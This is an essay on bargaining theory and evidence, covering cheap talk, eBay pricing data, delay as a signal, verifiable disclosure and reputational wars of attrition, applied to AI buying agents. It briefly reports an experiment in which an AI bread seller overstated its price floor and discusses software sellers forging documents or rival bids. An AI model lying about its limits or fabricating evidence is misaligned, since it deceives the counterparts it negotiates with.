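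A claim about priorities is therefore often easier to believe than a claim about a limit. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser imagine a job candidate who says that title matters most and that salary can stay where it is. The candidate gives up something on salary to make the claim about title believable. An agent buying a pump should take the seller more seriously if it says "I can't move on price, but I can deliver tomorrow and extend the warranty" than if it says only "I can't move on price," provided the delivery and warranty are worth something to the seller. The agent should also give more weight to claims from a supplier it will deal with again, since a supplier that blames "rising costs" too often will lose its regular customers.

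### Round-number prices on eBay

Backus, Blake and Tadelis found the trade-off between price and chance of sale in real bargaining. They studied 10.5 million eBay listings of collectibles, priced between $50 and $550, where buyers could offer less than the asking price. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower than those for items at nearby precise prices, but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. They also sold 10 to 14 days sooner, compared with an average of 39 days for all sales.

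A round price counts as cheap talk on this account because a seller who asks $100 could as easily have asked $103. The researchers take the round number as an admission that the seller is ready to bargain, and the precise number as a claim to be firm. For both to be credible, firm sellers must do better with a high price and a low chance of sale, and eager sellers must do better the other way round. Suppose that a precise price leads to a sale at $80 with a 20% chance, and a round one to a sale at $73 with a 24% chance. The two are equally good for a seller with a reservation value of $38. Sellers with lower limits should choose the round number and those with higher limits the precise one. (These figures are illustrative, though close to the averages in the data.)

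The sellers' later behaviour fitted this account. When offered the same fraction of their asking price, sellers who had listed at round prices were more likely to accept, and made lower counter-offers if they didn't. Buyers seemed to understand the convention too, since they clicked on round-number listings more often.

One worry is that sellers with inferior goods might choose round numbers. The researchers checked this with British listings that were also visible to American buyers, whose search results showed prices in dollars, so £100 no longer looked round. After allowing for general differences between the two groups, British buyers offered about £2 less than Americans on listings at £100 and about £6 less at £200. This is good evidence that roundness itself affects offers. The effect is smaller than in the main comparison, so differences between the goods may explain part of the main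 result. However, the Americans saw the price in pounds once they opened the listing, which would also shrink the gap.

A buying agent could therefore treat a precise asking price as modest evidence of a firm seller. It should not treat the words "not a penny less" the same way without similar data on them. The eBay researchers measured how often sellers with precise prices failed to sell, and that risk discourages sellers who aren't firm from using precise prices.

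### How truthful people are in practice

Most of these models assume that people lie whenever they benefit from it. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory predicts. If so, a bare claim can be informative even where the theory implies that it can't be.

The best-known evidence comes from laboratory double auctions. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002), buyers and sellers with private limits could talk before bidding. The pairs realised more of the possible gains from trade than any equilibrium allows, especially when they talked face to face. They did this by agreeing on a single price that reflected both limits, which would hardly be possible if everyone lied freely. *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining with Communication* (McGinn, Thompson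 and Bazerman, 2003) reports a similar experiment in which pairs who could talk first achieved 98% efficiency, and attributes this to people disclosing their limits and responding in kind.

Other experiments give less reason for trust. Possajennikov and Saran (2018), in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, set up an auction in which rational traders could in theory have made every worthwhile deal. Talking face to face helped, but a fair number of people still misstated their limits, and some deals failed as a result. In an experiment summarised in Rutgers' *Efficiency Enhancing Communication in Bilateral Bargaining and in Social Dilemmas* (2015), traders captured 73% of the available surplus without talk, 81% when they talked at the "ex ante" stage, and only 70% when they talked at the "interim" stage. In economics, these terms normally mean before and after traders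 learn their own limits. A counterpart who tells an agent "this is my lowest" is speaking at the interim stage.

McGinn and Nöth (2012), in *Communicating Frames in Negotiations*, conclude from a review of experiments that speakers reveal more than is in their interest, and that listeners trust claims they can't check more than is rational in theory. They also cite evidence that negotiators benefit from dishonesty, and that those who expect it deadlock more often, especially when they aren't face to face. So the laboratory results don't show that an agent should trust claims as much as people do.

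These findings affect the agent's estimate of how often low-cost sellers claim high costs, which it uses in Bayes' rule. In the earlier example, where the seller's cost is $80 with probability 0.3 and $40 otherwise, suppose all the high-cost sellers say "I can't take less than $80" and half of the low-cost sellers are too honest to say it. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which is too low to raise the agent's best final offer above $40. The claim alone would justify an offer of $80 only if more than 79% of low-cost sellers refused to lie. The agent learns more when a seller doesn't make the claim, because under these assumptions that seller must have a low cost.

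An agent can't take the share of honest sellers from any single experiment and apply it everywhere. Much of the evidence for truthfulness comes from face-to-face conversations between people, while an AI agent usually negotiates in text. Its counterpart may also be another AI system with no discomfort about lying, like the bread seller that overstated its floor in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments. An agent should base its starting assumption on records of similar counterparts whose true limits were later revealed. Without such records, it should assume that bluffing is common.

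The share of honest sellers could also fall if agents reward the claim. Possajennikov and Saran tested a related possibility by sometimes pairing people with a computer that always submitted its true limit. In theory, this gives the other traders more reason to misstate their own limits, but the participants did not do so noticeably more. Real markets give sellers longer to learn. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023), in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, studied eBay's German site after it began letting desktop users attach messages to their offers in 2016. Negotiations were 14% less likely to fail when people used messages, and the benefit grew over the first four weeks as regular sellers changed what they wrote and their messages became more alike. Backus and Tadelis (2020) report in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* that experienced sellers were polite without gushing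 and pointed out fees that buyers might not expect. If "I can't go lower" reliably made buying agents pay more, sellers could learn to write that as quickly as the eBay sellers adapted their messages.

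## Costs, outside options and evidence that make firmness credible

Any seller can copy a sentence that makes buyers pay more, but a bluffing seller won't copy behaviour that costs it more than the higher price is worth. Whether firmness is a credible signal therefore depends on a ratio:

cost of holding out ÷ gain from being believed

If the ratio is below 1 for a seller with a real limit and above 1 for a bluffer, only the seller with the limit holds out, and economists say that the signal separates the two. A cost that both sellers would accept doesn't separate them, however large it is.

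Cramton (1984), in *Two Papers on Sequential Bargaining*, derived a consequence that applies to every bargaining procedure. Take a low-cost seller (L) whose cost is $40 and a high-cost seller (H) whose cost is $80. Let Q be a seller's chance of making the sale, with a later sale counting for less, and let R be its average revenue, discounted in the same way. Its expected profit is R minus its cost times Q. If neither seller can gain by behaving like the other, then

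R(L) − 40 × Q(L) ≥ R(H) − 40 × Q(H)

R(H) − 80 × Q(H) ≥ R(L) − 80 × Q(L)

Adding the two lines gives Q(L) ≥ Q(H), so the high-cost seller can't sell sooner or more often than the low-cost one. If Q(L) = Q(H), then R(L) = R(H). A seller that can only talk and make offers therefore can't earn more by being firm unless its firmness delays the sale or risks losing it.

### Proving a high cost by waiting

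Admati and Perry (1987), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, showed that bargainers can signal the strength of their position by delaying, because a high-cost seller has less profit to lose by waiting. In their model, the two sides take turns making offers, and either can delay its reply for as long as it likes. Only the buyer has a private limit in the model, but the same logic applies when the seller has one.

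Suppose the agent values an item at $100, the seller's cost is either $40 or $80, and each day of delay reduces each side's potential gain by 5%. If the agent knew the cost, the two would split the surplus about equally, as Ariel Rubinstein's standard model of alternating offers predicts for equally patient bargainers who can reply quickly. The price would be $70 with a low-cost seller and $90 with a high-cost one.

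The agent opens with an offer of $70. A seller whose cost is $40 can accept and make $30. A seller whose cost is $80 would lose $10 at that price, so it refuses, stays silent for some days and then asks for $90. The agent needs to know how long the silence must last before a seller whose cost is $40 would be unwilling to imitate it.

| Days of silence before asking $90 | Value today of the $40 seller's profit | Value today of the $80 seller's profit |
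|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.00 | $10.00 |
| 5 | $38.69 | $7.74 |
| 9 | $31.51 | $6.30 |
| 10 | $29.94 | $5.99 |
| 20 | $17.92 | $3.58 |

Ten days is the shortest wait that works, because any shorter wait leaves the $40 seller with at least the $30 profit it could have had at once. The wait must reduce profit to no more than (70 − 40) ÷ (90 − 40), or 0.6, of its original value. At 0.6, waiting costs the $40 seller $20, which is all it gains from the higher price. It costs the $80 seller only $4 of the $10 it would make from the deal.

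A shorter wait is not evidence if the agent always rewards it. If the agent paid $90 after five days, a $40 seller would do better by waiting than by accepting $70, so every seller would wait five days and the likelihood ratio would be 1. The required wait would be longer if sellers were more patient, reaching 51 days if they lost 1% a day instead of 5%.

Proving a limit this way leaves the $80 seller and the agent with about $6 each instead of $10. But if 70% of sellers have low costs, the agent still gains $22.80 on average, compared with $10 if it paid every seller $90.

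When a seller's cost can fall anywhere in a range, both its asking price and how long it waits can signal that cost. In Cramton's journal article *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (1984), the seller makes every offer and both sides have private limits. Sellers with higher costs ask for more and sell later, so the buyer can work out a seller's cost from its price. But sellers above a certain cost ask for more than any buyer would accept, and the buyer can't tell these sellers apart until a later round. Each round reveals more when delay causes larger losses, because a seller then also loses more by pretending to have a high cost.

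*Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Cramton, 1992) extends Admati and Perry's model to the case where neither side knows the other's limit. Both sides begin by saying nothing, and each grows more pessimistic as the other's silence continues, because a party with a lot to gain would have spoken sooner. The more impatient side eventually makes an offer that reveals its limit. The other accepts, or waits again before making a counter-offer, which the first accepts. Cramton presents this as one form that rational bargaining could take, since the model has many other equilibria.

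These models work only if the silent party can't be reached. In the example, the agent knows that the seller's cost is $80 as soon as the seller goes quiet, and both would gain by trading at $90 that day. But if the agent paid $90 on the first day, sellers with a cost of $40 would go quiet too. Admati and Perry avoid the problem by assuming that a party that has chosen to wait can't receive a new offer until the wait is over.

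*Only Time Will Tell* (Starkov, 2022) examines the case where nobody can make such a commitment and behaviour can change from one moment to the next. A brief costly gesture then proves nothing, because a bluffer could make it, collect the reward and stop. Costly signals can still work, but only by attrition, with the weakest type giving itself away at random times while the others carry on. The agent's belief in a real limit rises slowly and never reaches certainty. In the earlier example, the agent should raise its final offer from $40 to $80 once fewer than about 21% of low-cost sellers would still be refusing. If 10% of the remaining low-cost sellers gave in each day, this would take 15 days. Some bluffers may last much longer if they are trying to pass for a seller that never lowers its price.

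Data from eBay fit the idea that delay is informative, though its effect on prices was small. In *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, Fong and Waisman (2025) studied millions of negotiations in which sellers took 5.4 hours on average to make a counter-offer. Slow sellers might differ from fast ones in other ways, so they predicted each person's delay from that person's delay in an earlier negotiation with someone else over a different item. Doubling the seller's delay made buyers 6.3% less likely to make a counter-offer and the item 4.4% less likely to sell, but raised the final price by only $0.74. When buyers were slow, sellers were 5% more likely to accept their offers.

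The buyers mostly responded to slow sellers by giving up. That can be sensible when the seller's limit is credible, since learning that a seller's cost is high is sometimes a reason to buy elsewhere. Sellers who priced their goods high compared with similar items tended to wait longer, as the theory predicts. But Fong and Waisman can't tell whether a delay signalled a high limit or just a patient seller, and some buyers may have lost interest.

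### When a threat to leave is believable

A seller may refuse to lower its price because another customer has made an offer. Whether that offer should affect the price depends on how high it is. Suppose the seller's cost is $40, the agent's value is $100, both know these figures, and they would agree on $70 if there were no other customers. If another customer offers $60, the seller would make $20 by leaving and $30 by staying, so its threat to leave isn't believable and the price should remain $70. If the other customer offers $85, the seller would make $45 by leaving, so the agent has to pay at least $85 to keep the seller.

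An agent could easily concede too much because of the $60 offer. The offer raises the seller's reservation value from $40 to $60, and an agent that split the difference between $60 and $100 would pay $80. In the standard model, the agent should still pay only $70, because the seller would never take the $60. This result depends on the bargaining procedure. If the seller can leave as soon as the agent rejects the seller's offer, as in a quick deal by telephone, there are equilibria in which the agent believes the threat to leave and others in which it doesn't.

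An agent that has seen a rival's binding $85 bid knows that the seller can get $85, whatever the item cost, so it has little left to infer. If the agent has only heard about the bid, the claim is cheap talk, because a seller with no other buyer would also want the agent to believe there was one.

Thomas (2010), in *Equilibrium Behavior in a Model of Multilateral Negotiations*, studied this difference with a buyer who plays two sellers off against each other. Each seller has a private cost and makes an opening offer. If the buyer accepts neither, each seller can make one more offer, no higher than its first. When the buyer can't prove what the rival has offered, there are equilibria in which a seller doesn't cut its price, because the discount might be unnecessary. An AI selling agent could reasonably hold its price too when a buyer mentions a better offer elsewhere without proof.

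Being able to prove a rival offer doesn't always help the buyer. In Thomas's model, sellers know that an impatient buyer will accept a good opening offer, so they open with low prices. If a patient buyer can show each seller's offer to the other, both sellers may open with offers that aren't serious, and the buyer then has to wait for serious ones.

One side's outside option can also stop the other side from proving its limit. Wickelgren, in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, finds that a seller can end up worse off for having another market to sell in, because a buyer with a low value can no longer prove it through a long delay. The ten-day example has a similar problem if the agent can buy the item elsewhere for $92. Buying there at once is worth $8 to the agent, while waiting ten days to pay $90 is worth about $6, so the agent would leave and the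 honest $80 seller would lose the sale before it could prove its limit.

*An Empirical Analysis of Insistent Bargaining* (Send and Serena, 2022) examined 6.7 million eBay negotiations in which a buyer made an offer and the seller made a counteroffer. In 1.3% of them, the seller insisted by repeating its original asking price. Sellers did this more often when they were bargaining with several buyers over the same item, and when the asking price was already low for that kind of item. Real limits would produce both patterns. But insistence was also more common among inexperienced sellers and among those who had insisted with earlier buyers, which may reflect habit. Insistence was associated with fewer deals and no significant difference in price. These are correlations, so they don't show what insisting would do for any particular seller.

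### Proof, and what silence means without it

An honest seller with a document that a bluffer couldn't produce doesn't have to delay or risk the sale to be believed. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) uses the term "persuasion games" for situations in which sellers try to influence buyers with verifiable information. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in the same year, showed that such sellers may end up revealing everything, including what they would rather hide.

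The original argument was about the quality of goods, but it also works for costs. Suppose a seller's cost is equally likely to be $40, $50, $60, $70 or $80. Every seller can show a genuine invoice for free, and the agent pays $10 more than its best estimate of the cost. If all the sellers kept quiet, the agent would estimate $60 and pay $70. The $80 seller would rather show its invoice and get $90, and the $70 seller would rather show its invoice and get $80. The average cost of the remaining sellers is then $50, so the agent would pay them $60, and the $60 seller shows its invoice to get $70. The $50 seller follows for the same reason. Only the $40 seller stays silent, so the agent can infer its exact cost without an invoice.

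This result, known as unravelling, depends on the agent leaving a seller some profit after seeing the proof. If the agent offers exactly the proven cost, sellers have no reason to prove anything. Even a seller with a real limit might then withhold its invoice, so the agent shouldn't infer much from its silence.

If proof costs money, some sellers stay silent because it isn't worth buying. If a certified invoice costs $8, sellers with costs of $60, $70 and $80 still buy one, and each makes $2. The seller with a cost of $50 would also make $2 with an invoice, but it makes $5 by staying silent, because the agent estimates a silent seller's cost at $45 and pays $55. The agent can then infer that a silent seller's cost is $40 or $50. If the invoice costs more than $10, no seller buys one, so the agent learns nothing from silence.

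Ronald Dye's work on disclosure deals with sellers who may have no proof to show. A low-cost seller can then hide its invoice and pass for a seller that has lost its paperwork. Suppose 30% of sellers have high costs and no low-cost seller can forge a high-cost invoice. If all high-cost sellers have invoices, a seller that shows nothing must have a low cost. If only half of them have invoices, the probability that a seller showing nothing has a high cost is 0.18. If only a fifth do, the probability is 0.26, not much below the agent's initial 0.30. Before drawing conclusions from a missing document, an agent should find out whether honest sellers in that trade usually have one.

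The argument also depends on sellers being unable to lie in their disclosures. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* attributes this condition to strong antifraud laws.

### When the counterpart is software

None of these researchers tested AI counterparts, so the consequences for them are inference. Although waiting is almost no burden to a program, its owner loses money while goods sit unsold, so ten days of silence could still be informative. A long run of refusals is much weaker evidence, because software can produce one in minutes. At ten seconds each, 100 refusals would take about 17 minutes and cost the $40 seller in the delay example about three cents.

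Refusing can again lose the seller money if the agent might leave. Suppose each refusal had a 10% chance of ending the negotiation for good. After five refusals, the seller would have a 59% chance of still having a buyer, just below the 60% needed to separate the two sellers in the delay example. Five refusals would then be as informative as ten days of silence. This works only if the agent actually leaves at that rate and doesn't come back.

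Leaving has to be final for the counterpart as well. A seller's program that closes a chat after its "final offer" can open another one a minute later, perhaps under a new name, and ask for less. Walking out then risks little more than saying "I can't go lower". Walking out would be better evidence on a platform that ties all of a seller's sessions to one permanent account and shows when the seller has come back after a final offer.

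Documents are much weaker evidence when software can fabricate them. The document in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 45. If half the low-cost sellers could send a convincing forgery, the ratio would be 1.8, and the agent should keep its final offer at $40. A forwarded message or screenshot showing a rival bid is no harder to fake.

Authenticated records, such as an invoice the agent gets directly from the supplier or rival bids it sees on the platform, should be more reliable. Authentication shows where a record came from, but the seller may have left out a later rebate, and the rival bidder may be the seller's own second account. Some tests of AI agents let the agent pay to check a claim, and a check is most useful when it covers what the seller might have left out.

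A deposit can make lying costly without penalizing honest sellers. Suppose the seller claims a cost of $80 and leaves a deposit with the platform, which audits one claim in five and keeps the deposit if the claim is false. If the agent believes the claim, it raises its offer from $40 to $80, so a successful lie earns a low-cost seller an extra $40. The lie succeeds four times in five, and the seller loses its deposit the fifth time. Any deposit above $160 therefore makes lying unprofitable on average, while an honest seller gets its money back as long as the audits are accurate. The platform must hold the money in advance, because a promise to pay a penalty later is itself cheap talk.

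Deadlines and limits on offers are credible when the platform enforces them. Fong and Waisman report that eBay offers are valid for 48 hours. An expiry date alone is weak evidence, since a seller that can repeat the offer the next day has given up very little. A cap on the number of offers is more useful. Send and Serena report that each side on eBay can make at most three offers after the original asking price. A seller that uses its last offer to repeat $80 has given up its chance to ask for less, unless it can create a new listing.

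## Bluffing by refusing to move

Insistence can win concessions even when each side knows the other's limit. Suppose an agent values an item at $100, the seller's cost is $40, and both know these figures. Both then know that the seller would gain from a sale at $60, so a seller who refuses to go below $76 can't be hiding a high cost. The agent may still be right to pay $76, because it doesn't know whether the seller will ever give in.

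### Binding oneself to a price

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that costs and values alone can't settle such a negotiation. At any price between the two sides' limits, at least one side would have conceded more rather than lose the deal, and the other side knows it. A side concedes when it believes the other won't, so a party that can make itself unable to concede has the advantage.

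In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, including the lost bet, so he would rather lose the house. A seller who can see the bet has to take $16,000 or nothing. The bet changes the buyer's reservation value, so he isn't misrepresenting it. The tactic fails if the seller can pay the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. It also fails if the seller has already made a similar commitment to accept no less than $19,000, since there is then no sale.

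Instructions can bind a negotiator in the same way. Schelling imagines a buyer's representative whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and can't meet again for months. A hard price cap in an AI agent's instructions would work like this if the other side could verify it. Without verification, the agent could say "I'm not authorised to go higher" whether or not it was true.

Schelling also considers a buyer who has no such device. The buyer admits he would pay up to 20 but says he is resolved not to pay more than 16, and the seller gives in. Schelling asks whether the seller was fooled or convinced of the truth, since the buyer himself may not know what he would have done if the seller had held out. No hidden fact about cost or value would settle the question. Below, "bluffer" means a party that would eventually give in.

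Some sellers have a reason to refuse an offer that comes from outside the negotiation. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, study one party that bargains with two others at once, such as a company facing two unions. If the company concedes to one union, the other sees this and no longer believes the company is tough. A seller whose discounts are public is in a similar position, so its refusals are better evidence of what it will do next than of what the item cost it.

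### When only one side might be stubborn

Most sellers can't prove that they have bound themselves, but they can profit from the suspicion that they have. The game theorist Roger Myerson showed in 1991 that a little suspicion is enough. In his model, two parties alternate offers. One has a small probability of being a type that always demands the same share of the surplus and never accepts less, while the other is known to be flexible. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) explain in their survey *Reputational Bargaining* that the party that might be insistent gets close to its full demand whenever both sides are patient, and does so almost at once if offers follow each other quickly.

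An agent that refuses the seller's demand must expect the seller to back down soon. Each time the seller doesn't, the agent becomes more convinced that the seller never will, so there is some latest date by which the agent gives in. Suppose that date is Friday. A bluffing seller who has lasted until Thursday can get its full demand by waiting one more day, so on Thursday it would settle for only slightly less. The agent therefore has almost nothing to gain by holding out until Friday, and should give in on Thursday. The same reasoning then applies to Wednesday, and so on back to the start.

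### When both sides might be stubborn

Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000) extended the idea to negotiations in which either side might be stubborn. Each party has a known probability of being a commitment type, which demands a fixed share and accepts only offers at least that large. Otherwise the party is rational and can pretend to be committed. The two demands add up to more than the surplus, so a deal requires at least one side to give way.

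A committed party would never propose a compromise, so a rational party that proposed one would reveal that it isn't committed. It would then be the only side known to be flexible, and by Myerson's argument it would have to accept the other's demand almost immediately. Each party's only real decision is therefore when to give in. Economists call this a war of attrition. Abreu and Gul proved that bargaining takes this form under any procedure in which both sides can make offers frequently.

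In the opening example, the surplus is $60. Suppose the seller and the agent each demand 60% of it, so the seller asks for a price of $76 and the agent offers $64. Whichever side gives in gets $24, and the other gets $36. Both discount the future at a rate of 0.1 a day. The seller is committed with probability 0.10 and the agent with probability 0.05.

For a rational agent, waiting costs 0.1 × $24 = $2.40 a day. If the seller gives in first, the agent gains an extra $12. The two balance if the seller gives in at a rate of 0.2 a day. If sellers gave in faster than that, a rational agent would always wait, and if they gave in more slowly, it would concede at once. In general, player j concedes at the rate

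r_i(1 − a_j) / (a_i + a_j − 1)

where r_i is the other player's discount rate and a_i and a_j are the shares that the two demand. The top line is what player i loses by putting off acceptance, and the bottom line is what i gains if j gives in first. The agent and the seller are alike in these respects here, so the agent also concedes at a rate of 0.2.

Only bluffers give in, so a seller that holds out looks more and more likely to be committed. If z is its initial probability of being committed and F(t) is the probability that it concedes by day t, its reputation on day t, if it still hasn't conceded, is z/(1 − F(t)). For this seller, that is 0.10 × e^(0.2t), or about 0.27 after five days. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. A committed seller is certain to last five days and a bluffer has about a 30% chance, so the refusal has a likelihood ratio of about 3.4.

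The two reputations have to reach certainty at the same moment. If the seller's reached 1 first, a rational agent would give in at that point, and a bluffing seller who foresaw this would stop conceding shortly beforehand, which would break the equilibrium. At a rate of 0.2, the seller's reputation takes 11.5 days to reach 1 and the agent's takes 15. The agent makes up the difference at the start, by conceding immediately with some probability. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, gives a formula for this probability, which reduces to 1 − 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 when both sides concede at the same rate. If the agent doesn't concede immediately, its reputation jumps from 0.05 to 0.10, and the two reputations then rise together.

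| Days of refusal | Chance that the dispute lasts this long | Chance that the seller is committed | Chance that it is bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (just after the agent's chance to concede immediately) | 50% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 7% | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 2% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 11.5 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In this contest, a rational seller earns $30 on average and a rational agent earns $24, the same as the agent would get by giving in at the start. Only 0.5% of the disputes never end, but delay destroys part of the surplus in many of the others.

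Asking for more would hurt this seller. Suppose it insisted on a price of $88, which would give it 80% of the surplus, and sellers committed to that price were just as common. The agent would get only $12 by giving in, so waiting a day would cost it $1.20 and might gain it $24. The agent would keep waiting even if the seller gave in at a rate of just 0.05 a day, and at that rate the seller's reputation would take 46 days to reach 1, compared with 30 for the agent's. Because the seller's reputation would now be the slower one to reach 1, the seller would have to concede immediately with probability 0.55, and its average profit would fall from $30 to $24.

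Patience helps the seller. If the seller demanded $76 but discounted at half the agent's rate, the agent would have to concede immediately with probability 0.84. The seller may not even need to show that it is patient. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2015) studies a party whose opponent doesn't know which of two discount rates it has. When commitment is very rare and committed parties never change their demands, the opponent does about as badly as if it knew the party was the more patient type.

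### Giving in to a probable bluffer

On the fifth day, the agent thinks there is a 73% chance that the seller is bluffing, but it still can't do better on average than paying $76, even by waiting. Conceding to a bluffer therefore doesn't by itself show social deference, even if the agent strongly suspected the bluff.

The agent's decision depends on how soon the seller is likely to stop bluffing. Suppose sellers who had lasted this long gave in at a rate of 0.1 a day, and that rate never rose. Waiting would then gain the agent $1.20 a day on average and cost it $2.40, so it should pay at once, even though the seller is probably bluffing. At a rate of 0.3 a day, waiting would gain $3.60, and paying now would be a mistake. To call a concession deferential, an experimenter has to know this rate as well as whether the seller was telling the truth.

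Even then, a single negotiation would rarely show whether an agent gives in too readily. When the rate is exactly 0.2, a rational agent can give in on the first day or the tenth without losing anything on average. About 53% of rational agents in the example concede immediately. An agent that always did so would be conceding immediately more often than the model predicts, but this would show only over many negotiations. Holding out can also be a mistake, because an agent still refusing after 11.5 days would be waiting for a concession that could no longer come.

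### What people do in the laboratory

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2014), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in experiments. Two parties stated their demands at the same time. If the demands were incompatible, they stayed fixed and either party could give in at any moment. In some treatments, participants knew that the other party might be a computer that made a fixed demand and never conceded. In a control treatment, they always faced another person.

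Participants made the computer's demand more often when they could pass for the computer, as the theory predicts. Some instead opened by asking only for what the computer's demand would have left them. An evolutionary model by Abreu and Sethi, which Fanning and Wolitzky describe, suggests why such modest bargainers might persist. If some people always demand 60%, others who always ask for 40% reach agreement with them at once, while anyone who demands more than 60% fails to reach agreement with either group.

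Many participants also departed from the theory by asking for an equal split when they could have imitated the computer, and disputes lasted longer than the model predicts. Some of these participants may have been unwilling to take less than half, which would make them commitment types that the experimenters hadn't planted.

Suppose the delay came from bluffers who were slow to give up, so that bluffing sellers in the example conceded at a rate of 0.1 a day instead of 0.2. Five days of refusal would then raise the probability of a committed seller to only 0.16, so the agent should treat the refusal as weaker evidence of commitment. Yet it should also have paid on the first day, because waiting for slow bluffers to concede costs more than it brings in.

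Fanning and Wolitzky also review evidence about what a stubborn person is likely to insist on. In a 1979 experiment, Roth and Malouf had pairs divide the chances of winning a prize that was sometimes worth three times as much to one of them. Agreements clustered at either equal chances or equal expected winnings, which suggests that people hold out for shares they can defend as fair. When the prize was worth the same to both, they always split the chances equally.

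The same experiment casts doubt on one of the model's assumptions. In the model, a seller that drops from $76 to $75 has revealed that it was bluffing and must soon give in completely. Roth and Malouf's participants could adjust their demands slightly without this happening. An agent that sees a human seller take a dollar off the price shouldn't expect the seller to then give in completely.

### Ultimatums and hidden costs

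Refusing to move is less convincing when a party could have done something stronger. *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2025) considers disputes that either side might take to a court or an arbitrator. A party with a justified claim issues an ultimatum whenever it gets the chance, because it expects to win. A party with an unjustified claim sometimes bluffs by issuing one too. An ultimatum therefore doesn't prove that a claim is justified, but not issuing one is evidence that it isn't. The earlier version, *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (2021), concludes that opportunities to issue ultimatums can speed up or slow down the growth of a party's reputation.

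Suppose a committed seller would get the chance to call in an arbitrator at a rate of 0.1 a day and would always take it, while a bluffer never would. The agent can't see whether a chance has come up. If bluffers still give in at the same pace as before, five days of refusing without calling in an arbitrator raise the seller's reputation from 0.10 to 0.18, instead of the 0.27 it would reach if arbitration weren't available. An agent should therefore be sceptical of a supplier that insists on a disputed charge for weeks but never uses a cheap arbitration service that would settle it.

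Hidden costs also change the inference. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023) combines commitment types with a seller whose cost the buyer can't see. In the earlier example, the seller's cost is $40 with probability 0.7 and $80 otherwise. If commitment is very rare and the two sides are equally patient, the paper's results imply that the agent should open with $70. A seller with a cost of $40 accepts. A seller with a cost of $80 would lose money at that price, so waiting won't make it accept. That seller demands $100, and the agent pays it after a delay that halves the value of the deal on average.

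A $40 seller gains nothing by copying this demand, as in the earlier example of proving a high cost by waiting, because half of its $60 profit is the $30 it could have had immediately. So when costs are hidden, an extreme demand in reply to an offer of $70 is strong evidence of a high cost. If both sides know the cost, as in the war of attrition above, the same demand would only weaken the seller's position. The agent gains nothing from the $80 sellers but averages $21 overall, compared with $10 if it had offered everyone $90.

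### Do the results depend on the assumed types?

Pei and Vairo's result requires some sellers to be committed to demanding everything. They note that in a similar model by Fanning, which excludes such sellers, the parties agree without delay. This difference illustrates the main objection to the approach, that its conclusions depend on which stubborn types the theorist includes.

The initial probability that a seller is committed depends on how often committed sellers insist on the same price as bluffers. Suppose that 10% of sellers are committed to some price, and that a third of the bluffers insist on $76. If all the committed sellers also insist on $76, a seller who names that price is committed with probability 0.25, and the agent in the example should concede immediately with probability 0.8. If only a tenth of the committed sellers insist on $76, the probability of commitment is about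 0.03. The seller is then behind in the race, and the agent has no reason to concede immediately.

A small change to the types can reverse what a refusal means. Abreu and Gul discuss a type that demands a certain share but would accept 80% of it. In the example, this would be a seller who always asks for $76 but takes anything above $68.80. If the agent offers $69, this stubborn seller accepts. A rational seller refuses, because it can expect about $70 once both sides have stopped pretending to be stubborn. So the refusal would show that the seller was not the stubborn type.

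Fanning and Wolitzky describe another awkward case, a party that acts committed for a long time and then agrees to anything. If such parties outnumber the truly committed ones, their opponents should wait. An example would be a dealer whose "final" price always drops at the end of the month.

Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel showed in 2002 that alternatives elsewhere can remove the reward for stubbornness. Suppose the agent and the seller could each get $26 from someone else, which is more than the $24 that either would get by giving in but less than the $30 each would get from an even split. If one party convinced the other that it would never give in, the other would leave and take the $26. Neither therefore pretends to be stubborn, and they agree on $70 at once. Without stubborn types, the $26 alternative would not affect the price, just as the rival's $60 offer did not in the earlier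 example. When Heggedal and colleagues added outside options to the design that Embrey and colleagues had used, people imitated the aggressive computer less often, but they also walked away too often, so the bargaining was no more efficient.

*Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (Fanning, 2026) allows the buyer's value and outside option to be private. When there are many possible values and demands and commitment is very rare, the buyer accepts the seller's price or leaves immediately. In that setting, a counterpart that keeps refusing without leaving is not behaving as a rational bargainer would.

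Abreu and Gul reply that the details stop mattering as commitment becomes rare. Suppose commitment types exist for a wide range of demands, and their probability shrinks towards zero at the same rate on both sides. Each party can then secure a share close to the other's discount rate divided by the sum of the two discount rates. Equally patient parties split the surplus evenly and almost immediately, whatever the relative frequency of the different demands. Rubinstein's model, which has no commitment types, gives the same outcome. Compte and Jehiel's criticism is also much weaker in this case, because rational parties make moderate demands, and giving in to a moderate demand is better than taking a mediocre alternative.

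When both reputations start near zero, they take a long time to reach 1, so the one that grows faster gets there first even if it starts slightly behind. A party's reputation grows faster when its demand is more moderate. If the agent asks for an even split at $70 and the seller insists on $76, the agent's reputation grows at a rate of 0.5 a day and the seller's at 0.4. The seller should therefore give in immediately with a probability that approaches 1 as commitment becomes rarer.

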